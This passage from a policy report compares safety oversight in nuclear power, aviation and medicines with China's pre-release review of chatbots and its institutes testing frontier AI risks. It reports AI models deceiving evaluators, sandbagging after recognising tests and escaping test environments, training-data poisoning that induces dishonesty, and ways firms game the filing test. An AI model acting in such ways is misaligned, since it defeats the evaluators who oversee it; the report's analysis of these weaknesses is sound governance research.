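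These companies had good reason to pay to find faults in each other's plants, which companies do not normally do. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered several other reactors of similar design to shut down for changes. Another accident might have turned the public against the whole industry. Federal law also requires the owners of every reactor to contribute if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. The maximum contribution was only $5 million per reactor in 1979 but is now more than $150 million. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from the companies' dependence on each other's safety.

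Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility owns two reactors and an accident at any plant would cost it $100 million for each. A badly run plant in another state, with no connection to the utility, has a 2% chance of an accident each year. Better management there would cut the risk to 0.5% and save the utility an expected $3 million a year (1.5% of $200 million), far more than the cost of lending an engineer for two weeks.

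Chief executives have reasons to care about the grades. They learn each other's results at private meetings, which embarrasses the laggards, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. But peer pressure alone did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its managers were not up to the job, and the two top executives soon left. The NRC also keeps its own inspectors at every plant. INPO could be frank with utilities because it was not the regulator, but it relied on the NRC's presence to make them listen.

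American reactors ran at less than 60% of their capacity around 1980 and have run at about 90% since the early 2000s. Fewer unplanned shutdowns account for some of the gain, and no American power reactor has melted down since 1979. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and stronger companies bought weak plants. There was also at least one very near miss, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The public cannot see INPO's grades, so outsiders have little chance of noticing problems that INPO misses.

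### What separated success from failure

| Case | Who understood the danger | Who could act | What linked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | TEPCO's tsunami engineers | TEPCO's executives and NISA | Very little; executives deferred the warning and NISA did not press them |
| China's medicines review | Reviewers, once the agency had hired enough | The same agency | Reviewers' findings fed directly into its decisions |
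| 737 MAX | Boeing's engineers and test pilots | Boeing's managers and the FAA | Company employees who reported to company managers |
| INPO | Visiting engineers from other utilities | Chief executives and the NRC | Grades, insurance premiums and the threat of a shutdown |

NISA and the FAA worked under very different systems but failed in similar ways. In both cases, company engineers had found the danger, their managers wanted to avoid delay, and the regulator either did not know enough to ask the right question or did not insist on an answer. Both failures are examples of the expertise-authority gap, although the FAA had some of the expertise itself and its leaders still hesitated.

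The two successes closed the gap by different means. China put more experts inside the body that makes the decision. The American utilities kept the experts in industry but sent them to inspect other companies' plants, with a regulator ready to step in. Either method could work for AI, but the Chinese one requires enough money to hire reviewers, and the American one requires firms that suffer when a rival has an accident.

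Separating the regulator from the promoter seems to help less than the Diet's commission hoped. The FAA formally lost its mandate to promote aviation in 1996, long before it certified the MAX, and the NRA was independent when it accepted Hamaoka's false data. By contrast, one goal of China's reformed agency was to encourage innovation. Independence makes it easier for a regulator to refuse an application, as at Tsuruga, but someone still has to notice the grounds for refusing.

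### How far the analogies reach

Researchers often look to these industries for models of AI oversight. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that work on domestic safety regulation is "quite optimistic" about building on such frameworks. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system for frontier AI based mainly on the FAA's certification of aircraft designs. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites aviation as a field that rejects manufacturers' self-attestation. The FAA does issue the certificate itself, but Boeing employees approved much of the work behind it.

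AI has fewer agreed standards. Investigators could show that Chubu had cheated because it had departed from the stated method for its earthquake calculations. No comparable method exists for calculating how much a model would help someone build a weapon, so honest evaluators may disagree, and a dishonest developer can more easily choose a method that favours its model. One proposed remedy is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear regulators already rely on safety cases, but *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) reports that attempts to extend them to AI in such industries are few, limited and based on hypothetical systems.

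AI also changes much faster than the products these regulators review. Boeing waited about five years for the MAX's certificate, and the NRA spent nine years on Hamaoka's earthquake estimate, while developers replace a frontier model within months. China's 60-day limit for reviewing clinical trial applications is closer to what AI would need, but drug reviewers work with a product that will not change after approval. An AI developer may update a model every few weeks, so regulators would have to decide when small amendments add up to a new design, a question the FAA got wrong with the 737.

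Useful accident data are also scarcer for AI. Aviation and nuclear regulators learn from thousands of minor failures that companies must report in standard forms, and insurers can use these reports to set premiums. AI incidents are numerous, but few provide much information about the rare catastrophes that worry frontier evaluators. AI is easier to study in one respect, because an evaluator can copy a model and attack it as often as computing power allows, which is impossible with a nuclear reactor.

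Regulators in the older industries also got many of their powers only after people had died. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the United States began requiring approval for new medicines only after a toxic product killed more than 100 people in 1937, and raised aviation standards sharply after a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Both disasters had an obvious cause and a limited toll. A government that waits for a serious AI accident before strengthening oversight is assuming that the first one will be small enough to learn from.

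INPO may be the hardest of the four to copy. American utilities mostly served separate regions and did not compete for customers, so they could show each other their weaknesses with little commercial risk. AI developers compete directly, and one may gain customers when another has an accident. Oil companies also compete. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO and warned against putting it under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby. In 2011 the companies created a Center for Offshore Safety under that lobby.

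## How does China check AI models before release?

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China needs a filing number from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Officials test the chatbot before they issue the number. This pre-release review gives the state the compulsory access that advocates of central direction say it provides. It is harder to establish what the officials look for and how good they are at finding it.

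### One chatbot's route to the public

Suppose a Guangzhou start-up has trained its own language model and built a chatbot on it. The city government's guide for local firms, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the filing and registration steps.

1. The company registers itself, and then its algorithm, in a national online system. It submits a letter of commitment, an account of how it meets its safety responsibilities, a self-assessment and a description of the algorithm for the public.
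2. It tells the provincial cyberspace office that it wants to launch, and receives the form for a separate filing that covers large models.
3. It tests the model and writes up the results. The file includes a safety assessment, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. It hands over the file together with test accounts. Some have the company's added content filters switched on and others have them switched off.
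5. The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it objects, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model, and submits again.
6. The national office reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. A company that fails here has to file again.
7. The CAC issues a number and adds the chatbot to a public list. The company must then display the model's name and number in its product.

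Companies first file with the existing algorithm registry for recommendation systems, which allowed them to file up to 10 working days after launch. The generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 refer to the same registry, but officials added a second, much more demanding procedure, the large-model filing. Lawyers told Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, that algorithm registration was largely a formality, while the large-model filing involved repeated testing by the authorities. Both filings still apply, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

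An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou described the testing to the Financial Times in July 2024, in a report quoted by Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. A special team from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) came to the office and worked in the conference room. The company failed the first time, and the reason wasn't clear to it. It asked competitors what they had done, made some guesses and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

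If a company builds an app on another company's model, and that model already has a filing number, the company registers the app with the local cyberspace office and does not have to submit a safety assessment. A company that uses AI only internally generally needs neither registration nor an assessment.

### Registration or licence?

Two prominent scholars have described this system in nearly opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model's safety satisfied them. The difference matters a lot for frontier models, because licensing lets the state keep a dangerous model off the market rather than just know that it exists.

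Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. Their accounts support Sheehan on public-facing chatbots, since officials got access before launch and could keep a product offline. One lawyer said a company could not really fail, because it could adjust a model that did not pass and try again. Some companies might repeat this for a long time. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or just forwarded the documents to Beijing.

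Those interviews took place between April and June 2024, when the procedure was changing constantly, and much of it is now more settled. According to the Guangzhou guide, both the provincial and the national office test models, which answers the lawyers' question for at least one province. Use of the lighter route for apps has also grown quickly, and Zhang's description fits that route fairly well. The large-model filing still works as a licence, though it isn't called one. When Apple's AI service completed the process, the state newspaper China Daily ran the headline *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

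Apple's case shows that the requirement binds very large companies too. Tate (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* that regulators cleared the service in July 2026, with Alibaba and Baidu as Apple's expected partners. Apple had launched it in the United States in October 2024, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from the review and how much from finding partners. In November 2026 Apple completed a further filing to cover its tablets and laptops, so officials do not treat one clearance as covering every device.

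### How many services have passed?

China had 190 filed services in August 2024, according to Bit Wise, and 346 by the end of March 2025, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, plus 955 apps on the lighter route.

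New filings have risen from about 37 a month in 2025 to 66 a month in September and October 2026. The increase could mean that the CAC has more reviewers, that companies have learned what it wants, or that each review has become shallower, and the published totals don't show which.

In 2025, 446 services completed the filing, about 15 times the number of notable Chinese models in Stanford HAI's count, so most of these services cannot be near the frontier. The CAC therefore spends most of its effort on products that pose no catastrophic risk, though they may well produce banned content.

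### What the test covers

Since 1 November 2025, these reviews have used a national standard as their benchmark, GB/T 45654-2025, which is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It is formally a recommended standard, but according to its introduction, its purpose is to support filing, registration and testing. It lists 31 safety risks in five groups and requires each company to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers them all.

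| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
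| Failure in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine, finance or counselling | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions that the model should refuse, and it has to cover only the first two groups of risks. The second contains questions that the model should answer even though they touch on sensitive topics, such as China's political system, its history and its official martyrs, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all will fail.

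In practice, companies may prepare far more questions than the standard requires. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the second set concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according to the passage quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024). It is unclear whether the CAC has since lowered its demands to the standard's minimums.

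Politics is the most sensitive part of the test, but the standard also covers many harms that regulators elsewhere worry about, including defamation, discrimination and bad medical advice. A company must not train on data from a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy", and must get consent before training on personal information. The company must also audit its code, look for hidden backdoors in the model and watch for attempts to manipulate it.

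The 31 risks leave out dangerous capabilities almost entirely. None is about help with biological or chemical weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, or a model's escape from human control. An examiner could count a bomb recipe under terrorism, national security or harm to health, but those headings concern what a chatbot says. A model that can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a bank's software might do so without writing anything forbidden.

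### What a pass requires

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, and people read the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Testers then make a second draw of at least 1,000 questions and check the answers with software, using the same pass mark.

The standard sets no separate pass mark for any single risk and gives no extra weight to the worst ones. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, and 50 of them, the minimum, deal with promoting terrorism or extremism. If the 1,000 questions drawn for the test reflect the bank, about 25 will be on that subject. The model could give unacceptable answers to all 25, do equally badly on three other risks with 50 questions each in the bank, and still pass with exactly 900 acceptable answers.

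The refusal tests are stricter. A model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. Even so, if a risk has only the minimum 20 questions in a bank of 500, about 12 of them would appear among the 300 that the model should refuse, so it could answer all of them and still pass.

An average is a sensible measure for common harms, but not for harms that are serious even if they happen only once. If a chatbot defames somebody in 2% of its answers, a sample of 1,000 will probably reveal the problem, and the company can reduce the rate. But a chatbot that gave a workable recipe for a nerve agent in one answer out of 1,000 would still score 99.9%.

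Companies can also prepare their models specifically for the test. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies to bypass the 2,000-question Chinese* summarises another Wall Street Journal report, which describes a "cottage industry" of agencies that do this. The standard calls for monthly updates to companies' question banks, which should help a little. But it also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, and then testing the model again. If a company trains and tests on the same questions, its score will be a poor measure of how the chatbot handles new ones. The officials' own questions are a better check if companies do not know them in advance.

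### Who are the reviewers?

At least three groups take part in the checks: the CAC's national staff, the provincial cyberspace offices and outside firms. Some of Bit Wise's lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced testing to third parties, but they did not name any.

A tender from the Shanghai cyberspace office, *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项*, gives a rare view of such an arrangement. The office asks a contractor to complete at least 28 safety assessments of AI models and other online services before 20 November 2026. The contractor must supply a team of at least 10 people, including two senior and three mid-level engineers, and its project leader needs a master's degree. At least two people work on site, where their tasks include answering companies' calls about filing and helping them complete the forms. The office asks for experience with blockchains, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, but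 the tender does not mention biology, weapons or offensive hacking.

Just three of Shanghai's notices between July and November 2026 list 39 newly filed services, so either the contractor must do more than the minimum or someone else must test many of the city's models.

The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, helped to draft the standard, but it is unclear what part, if any, it plays in testing individual models. More than twenty companies also helped, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Evans thought a capable bureaucracy needs this kind of closeness to industry. But developers helped to write the standard used to assess their own models, and outsiders can't easily judge how independent the oversight is because they can't see how strictly officials apply the standard.

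The CAC does not publish how many people review models, what qualifications they have, what they ask or how long a review takes. It lists the services that pass but not those that fail or are withdrawn. Outsiders cannot compare the number of reviewers with the backlog, as they could during the medicines reform.

There is little evidence that the CAC is overloaded. One of the lawyers interviewed in 2024 said that the agency was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering sorting models by risk, so that only the riskiest got a full review. It had recently relaxed its checks on data exports partly for that reason. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" the filing process and reduce companies' costs. A lighter route for apps has since reduced the CAC's workload somewhat, but an app qualifies if its underlying model already has a filing number, regardless of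 how dangerous the app might be.

A rough calculation suggests that the basic test is not very demanding. Its manual part requires reading about 1,600 answers. If officials repeated that part once for each of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026, at a minute per answer, they would need about 3,550 hours, which eleven people could complete in two months. Two rounds at both the provincial and the national level would take about 44 people. Frontier models require a different kind of evaluation, and a single test of whether a model helps with a biological attack may occupy specialists for weeks.

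### How much depends on the province?

Companies file through their local office, so their experience depends partly on where they are. The lawyers who gave conflicting accounts in 2024 may have been describing different provinces.

Filings are also heavily concentrated. Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026). On the lighter route, Shanghai had registered 211 services by August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). Guangdong, home to Shenzhen's technology industry, had registered only 47 by late April. Differences in industry could explain part of that gap, and differences in how eagerly local offices register apps the rest. An office in Beijing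 or Shanghai sees enough models to build up experience, while one in a poor inland province may see very few.

Local governments also treat the number of filings as an industrial achievement, as the title of Beijing's announcement shows. In Shanghai's Xuhui district, the office for promoting industrialisation set aside 1.25 million yuan (about $175,000) to coach local firms through the process and test their algorithms regularly, according to its tender, *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务*. The coaching may make products safer, and small firms surely need it, but the officials who pay for it want more local companies to pass the review. The national office's second review is valuable because its staff gain less from the success of any one city's firms.

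### What happens to companies that skip the process?

Enforcement began before the generative AI rules took effect, and it went through app stores, so the government didn't have to find every developer itself. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. It told their developers that they lacked the necessary licences, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023).

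In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI and made unfiled models one of its first targets. 朱 and 吕 (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, report that the campaign's first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content. They also describe a company that used a filed model in its product and assumed it needed no paperwork of its own, until local inspectors made it comply.

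Few AI regulators could match this scale of enforcement. But the total combines missing paperwork with many other offences, so it does not show how many products posed a serious danger. Small firms that misunderstand the rules are also the easiest to catch. According to the argument about dual mandates, officials would find it harder to hold back a flagship model that the national plan depends on. The CAC does not publish refusals, so the public cannot tell whether or how often it has done this.

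### Would the system work for frontier risks?

On an optimistic reading, China has already built the difficult part. It has a legal requirement that companies take seriously, access to models before release, and the power to make a developer change a model or wait. The accounts without added filters are especially useful, because people evaluating frontier models also want to know what a model can do when its outer safeguards fail. Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that reusable tools such as the algorithm registry let Chinese regulators build expertise with each new set of rules. Bit Wise likewise suggested that a licensing system could become a powerful tool for governing frontier risks.

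The government can also change the test fairly quickly. The current standard began as a technical document in February 2024, became a national standard 14 months later, and took effect six months after that. Officials could add a section on biological weapons without a new law. They could keep the work manageable by giving the harder tests only to the few dozen most capable models.

Sceptics reply that the CAC's skill lies in controlling content. A trained reader can quickly see that an answer insults a national hero, but cannot tell whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work, whether a piece of code is a serious weapon, or whether a model is behaving well because it has recognised a test. Experience with censorship does little to improve these technical judgements. An agency that has spent years on censorship may also keep hiring and promoting people who are good at it, since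 its leaders will notice a political mistake long before they notice a missed capability.

The present evidence supports the optimists on access and enforcement but the sceptics on evaluation. Nothing in the standard or the Shanghai tender suggests that reviewers test for catastrophic capabilities, although they might do so in private. The expertise-authority gap is unusual here because the officials who can block a model also examine it, but with expertise in other kinds of risk. Other Chinese institutions have begun to work on frontier risks, and the CAC could narrow the gap by making their results a condition of filing.

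Better tests would not solve the problem of timing. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a powerful model, use it internally or offer it only abroad without going through the process. A stolen or misbehaving model could do damage at any of those stages. Changes after launch are also hard to police. Under the standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but 朱 and 吕 note that public rules set no precise threshold for when fine-tuning a filed model requires a new filing. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the filing details of only one service.

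## Can Chinese institutions judge frontier risks and act on them?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a chatbot off the market, but its published tests barely cover dangerous capabilities. Most of the known Chinese specialists who study these capabilities work in institutes that cannot stop a release.

### Who tests for dangerous capabilities?

| Institution | Host | Leading figures | Relevant work | Power over a release |
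|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Zhou Bowen, director | Tests Chinese and foreign models for hacking, persuasion, deception and other risks | None known |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Industry ministry | Wei Kai, its representative on the national AI safety standards group | Runs regular safety tests, mostly with anonymous results | None known, though it issues certificates |
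| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi | Researches AI safety and audits the security of AI agents | None known |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network centred on Tsinghua University | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Represents China abroad and advises the government | None known |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published some of the most extensive tests. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and connects Chinese and foreign experts, issued a framework for managing frontier risks. According to the newsletter Import AI, the laboratory tested roughly 20 Chinese and Western models in an assessment of about 100 pages and reached conclusions similar to those of Western researchers. Later tests added 17 complex hacking scenarios and showed that corrupting only 1% to 5% of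 a model's training data could make it dishonest about unrelated subjects. But the laboratory exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry, so it has a mild version of the dual mandate.

CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests models more regularly. In July 2025 it released assessments of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to the newsletter ChinAI. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Most of its published results are anonymous, so customers can't tell which products did badly. For its 2026 tests, CAICT invited companies to register and offered them certificates. A developer can avoid having a weak model tested by not registering, unless it has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which anyone can download and test.

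In February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, notes that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks. It was unclear when CAICT would test the rest. Its published results had already narrowed in 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models. CAICT is clearly interested in loss of control but has not yet shown that it can measure that risk.

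The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in February 2025, has released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a user's computer. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre, evaluates models. The United States put the academy on a trade blacklist in 2025, which makes it an awkward partner for American officials.

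*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy have collectively tested for both political and catastrophic risks. Some tests look for answers that harm China's national image, while others check whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work is sometimes unclear. The institutes' leaders are well known, but the number of biologists or experienced hackers on staff would be a better guide to quality, and it is much harder to find out.

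### Why China's AI safety institute does not test models

The China AI Safety and Development Association was launched in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, as "China's version of an AI Safety Institute". It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the institutes described above and research groups under the industry ministry, whereas Britain and the United States had created new government offices to test models. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

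Singer and colleagues found that the association's main function was to speak for China in international discussions. Its network structure lets the government benefit from several rival institutes without choosing among them. It also lets China join talks on catastrophic risk without imposing tests that might slow its developers. One member, a centre for industrial development under the industry ministry, has little connection to AI safety and may be there to represent economic growth. The association's leaders have credibly claimed government support, but the exact relationship is unclear.

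A network was a sensible way to begin, because the experts could keep their laboratories and staff. However, if one member finds a model dangerous and another finds it safe, the association has no known power to decide which is right. Its members probably have more influence as individuals. Xue Lan, for example, advises the State Council and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance.

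### Who has the authority?

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026, centers on the expertise-authority gap, which it finds in both China and the United States. It concludes that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

Chinese agencies divide authority over AI by subject. The CAC covers online content, algorithms and data, while the industry ministry handles industrial policy and technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, coordinates investment and infrastructure. The science ministry funds research, the police and state security ministries deal with cybercrime and intelligence, and the foreign ministry conducts international negotiations.

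Suppose the Shanghai laboratory finds that a new Chinese model can break into a power company's network without human help. The CAC could hold up a public chatbot based on the model. The police could treat it as a network security problem, and the industry ministry could start work on a standard. The planning commission might want the model in thousands of factories. Each agency has a reasonable claim to be involved, but none clearly has the job of deciding whether the developer may release the model at all.

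The institutes may also lack some of the access they need. Asia Society sees no sign that the institutes have close enough ties with cyber and biological security agencies to test models under classified conditions. The institutes have good relations with Chinese developers, but their evaluators do not seem to work as closely with those developers as American government testers do with American companies.

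Warnings about frontier AI risks could reach China's top leaders by two routes. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, oversees the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) through a party commission. Asia Society therefore expects the CAC's assessments of AI threats to move quickly towards the leadership. Ding Xuexiang, another member of the Standing Committee, oversees science and technology, which offers a second route. Assessments that go through the CAC are probably biased, because its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.

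Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" because Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders instead of putting one of them in charge of all of AI. It bases this on mandates and careers, but does not describe a case in which ministries missed a dangerous model because responsibility was divided. Some of the security agencies also work in secret, so one of them could already have a capable evaluation team whose work outside scientists could not check.

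### How frontier risks entered official documents

Since 2024 Chinese officials have written about frontier risks in growing detail, mostly in documents that companies are not obliged to follow.

| Date | Document or statement | What it contributed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | China's first such framework, with substantial treatment of frontier risks | Advisory |
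| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | More on misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, loss of control, and a system for grading risks | Advisory |
| October 2025 | Revised Cybersecurity Law | A general clause on AI | Binding |
| June 2026 | State Council meeting | A call for testing, certification and tiered rules | Policy direction; ministries still have to write the rules |
| July 2026 | Industry ministry's safety benchmark | A shared platform for testing generative AI | In development |
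| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI agents, robots, autonomous cyberattacks and deception of evaluators | Advisory |
| 2026 | Legal scholars' proposals for an AI law | Duties to monitor and prevent extreme risks | Unofficial drafts |

All three frameworks come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The early versions identified dangers better than they addressed them. In version 2.0, TC260 warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposed strengthening the assessment of how security flaws spread, a remedy the Carnegie Endowment called unsatisfying.

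TC260 prepared its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the CAC's guidance with research institutes, companies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The risks it lists include models that deceive evaluators, conceal what they can do, or gain computer access without permission. TC260 cites industry reports of models that deliberately did worse after recognising a test, and of others that broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also warns that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can predict or control.

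The CAC's filing test does not yet cover these risks. The framework makes promoting innovation the "first priority", but it also calls for prompt action against threats to national security and human survival.

In a television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the framework was guidance and not mandatory law, but that regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Firms that depend on the CAC's goodwill therefore have good reason to read it carefully. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly argues that the CAC has held back from issuing new binding rules and keeps its influence by updating the framework each year.

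The State Council's statement could matter more, because the ministries answer to it. On 29 June 2026, a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang called for better testing and certification systems. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) takes this to mean that Beijing is "getting ready to gate model releases". With gating, an evaluator's finding would be a reason to delay a launch, but only if the ministries specify which models need a test, who runs it and what counts as a failure.

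The industry ministry's first move after the meeting was less ambitious. Two weeks later, one of its research centres began recruiting companies and experts to build a benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will cover 31 risks in five categories. The CAC's content standard also has 31 risks in five groups, so the new benchmark probably covers many of the same risks. CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, already had a benchmark that included deception and loss of control.

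Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI, according to the analyst Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. She cautions that Chinese leaders may not mean what foreign safety researchers mean by the term, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to politics, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology. An official told to prevent loss of control might therefore respond with stricter content rules or a ban on foreign chips.

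### What do developers and outside testers publish?

If the official documents had changed how developers behave, one might expect them to publish more safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on a count by SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

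| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine early results are among the 31. The other 13 releases presumably had some safety disclosure, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

These figures measure openness, which is only loosely related to how much developers test. A developer may have tested a model privately, and any company that filed a public chatbot had to give the CAC a safety assessment that outsiders never see. The average of 95 releases per company also suggests that the count includes many small models and variants, which may not each need a full evaluation. Even so, publishing test results at launch would let other experts find mistakes before a model spreads, and companies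 did this for about one release in 95.

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. People they met at the Shanghai conference said that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as rule compliance, and that regulators cared mainly about information control. If so, developers will test for catastrophic risks when a rule requires it. Several also blamed American chip restrictions for leaving too little computing power for safety tests. Developers have an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because thoroughly testing a large model uses a lot of the same scarce chips.

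Concordia AI provides a partial substitute by testing models itself. Its monitoring platform tests public models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its risk index combines scores for dangerous abilities with scores for safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. A highly capable model can therefore have a low risk index if its safeguards work well.

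*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported early results in which the highest risk index rose in all four areas within a year, by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for the American GPT and Claude models stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in at least some areas. AI Safety in China summarized the results for early 2026 by saying that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control was stagnating. After a new version of the platform appeared in July, Concordia AI reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may have changed the tests, so this rise is hard to compare with the earlier percentages.

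Such an index can fall even as a model's potential for harm rises. Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 for hacking ability and refuses half of all dangerous requests. If the index is ability multiplied by the share of dangerous requests the model doesn't refuse, it comes to 20. The next version scores 80 for ability but refuses 80% of dangerous requests, so its index falls to 16. The new version is safer as long as its safeguards stay in place. But if the developer publishes the weights, a criminal can remove the safeguards, and the index rises to 80, compared with 40 for the earlier version without safeguards.

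Foreign governments also test Chinese models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of comparable American models. The model seemed to resist some attacks better than other open Chinese models, though. American assessments of Chinese models can be politically charged, as Asia Society points out, but the weights of GLM-5.2 are public, so Chinese institutes could repeat the tests and publish a rebuttal.

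### Open weights and export controls

Publishing a model's weights is a severe test for any oversight system because nobody can take them back. A regulator that finds a fault in a chatbot can order the company to switch it off, but an order to withdraw open weights doesn't remove the copies on other people's computers. In Framework 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models as hard for outsiders to audit.

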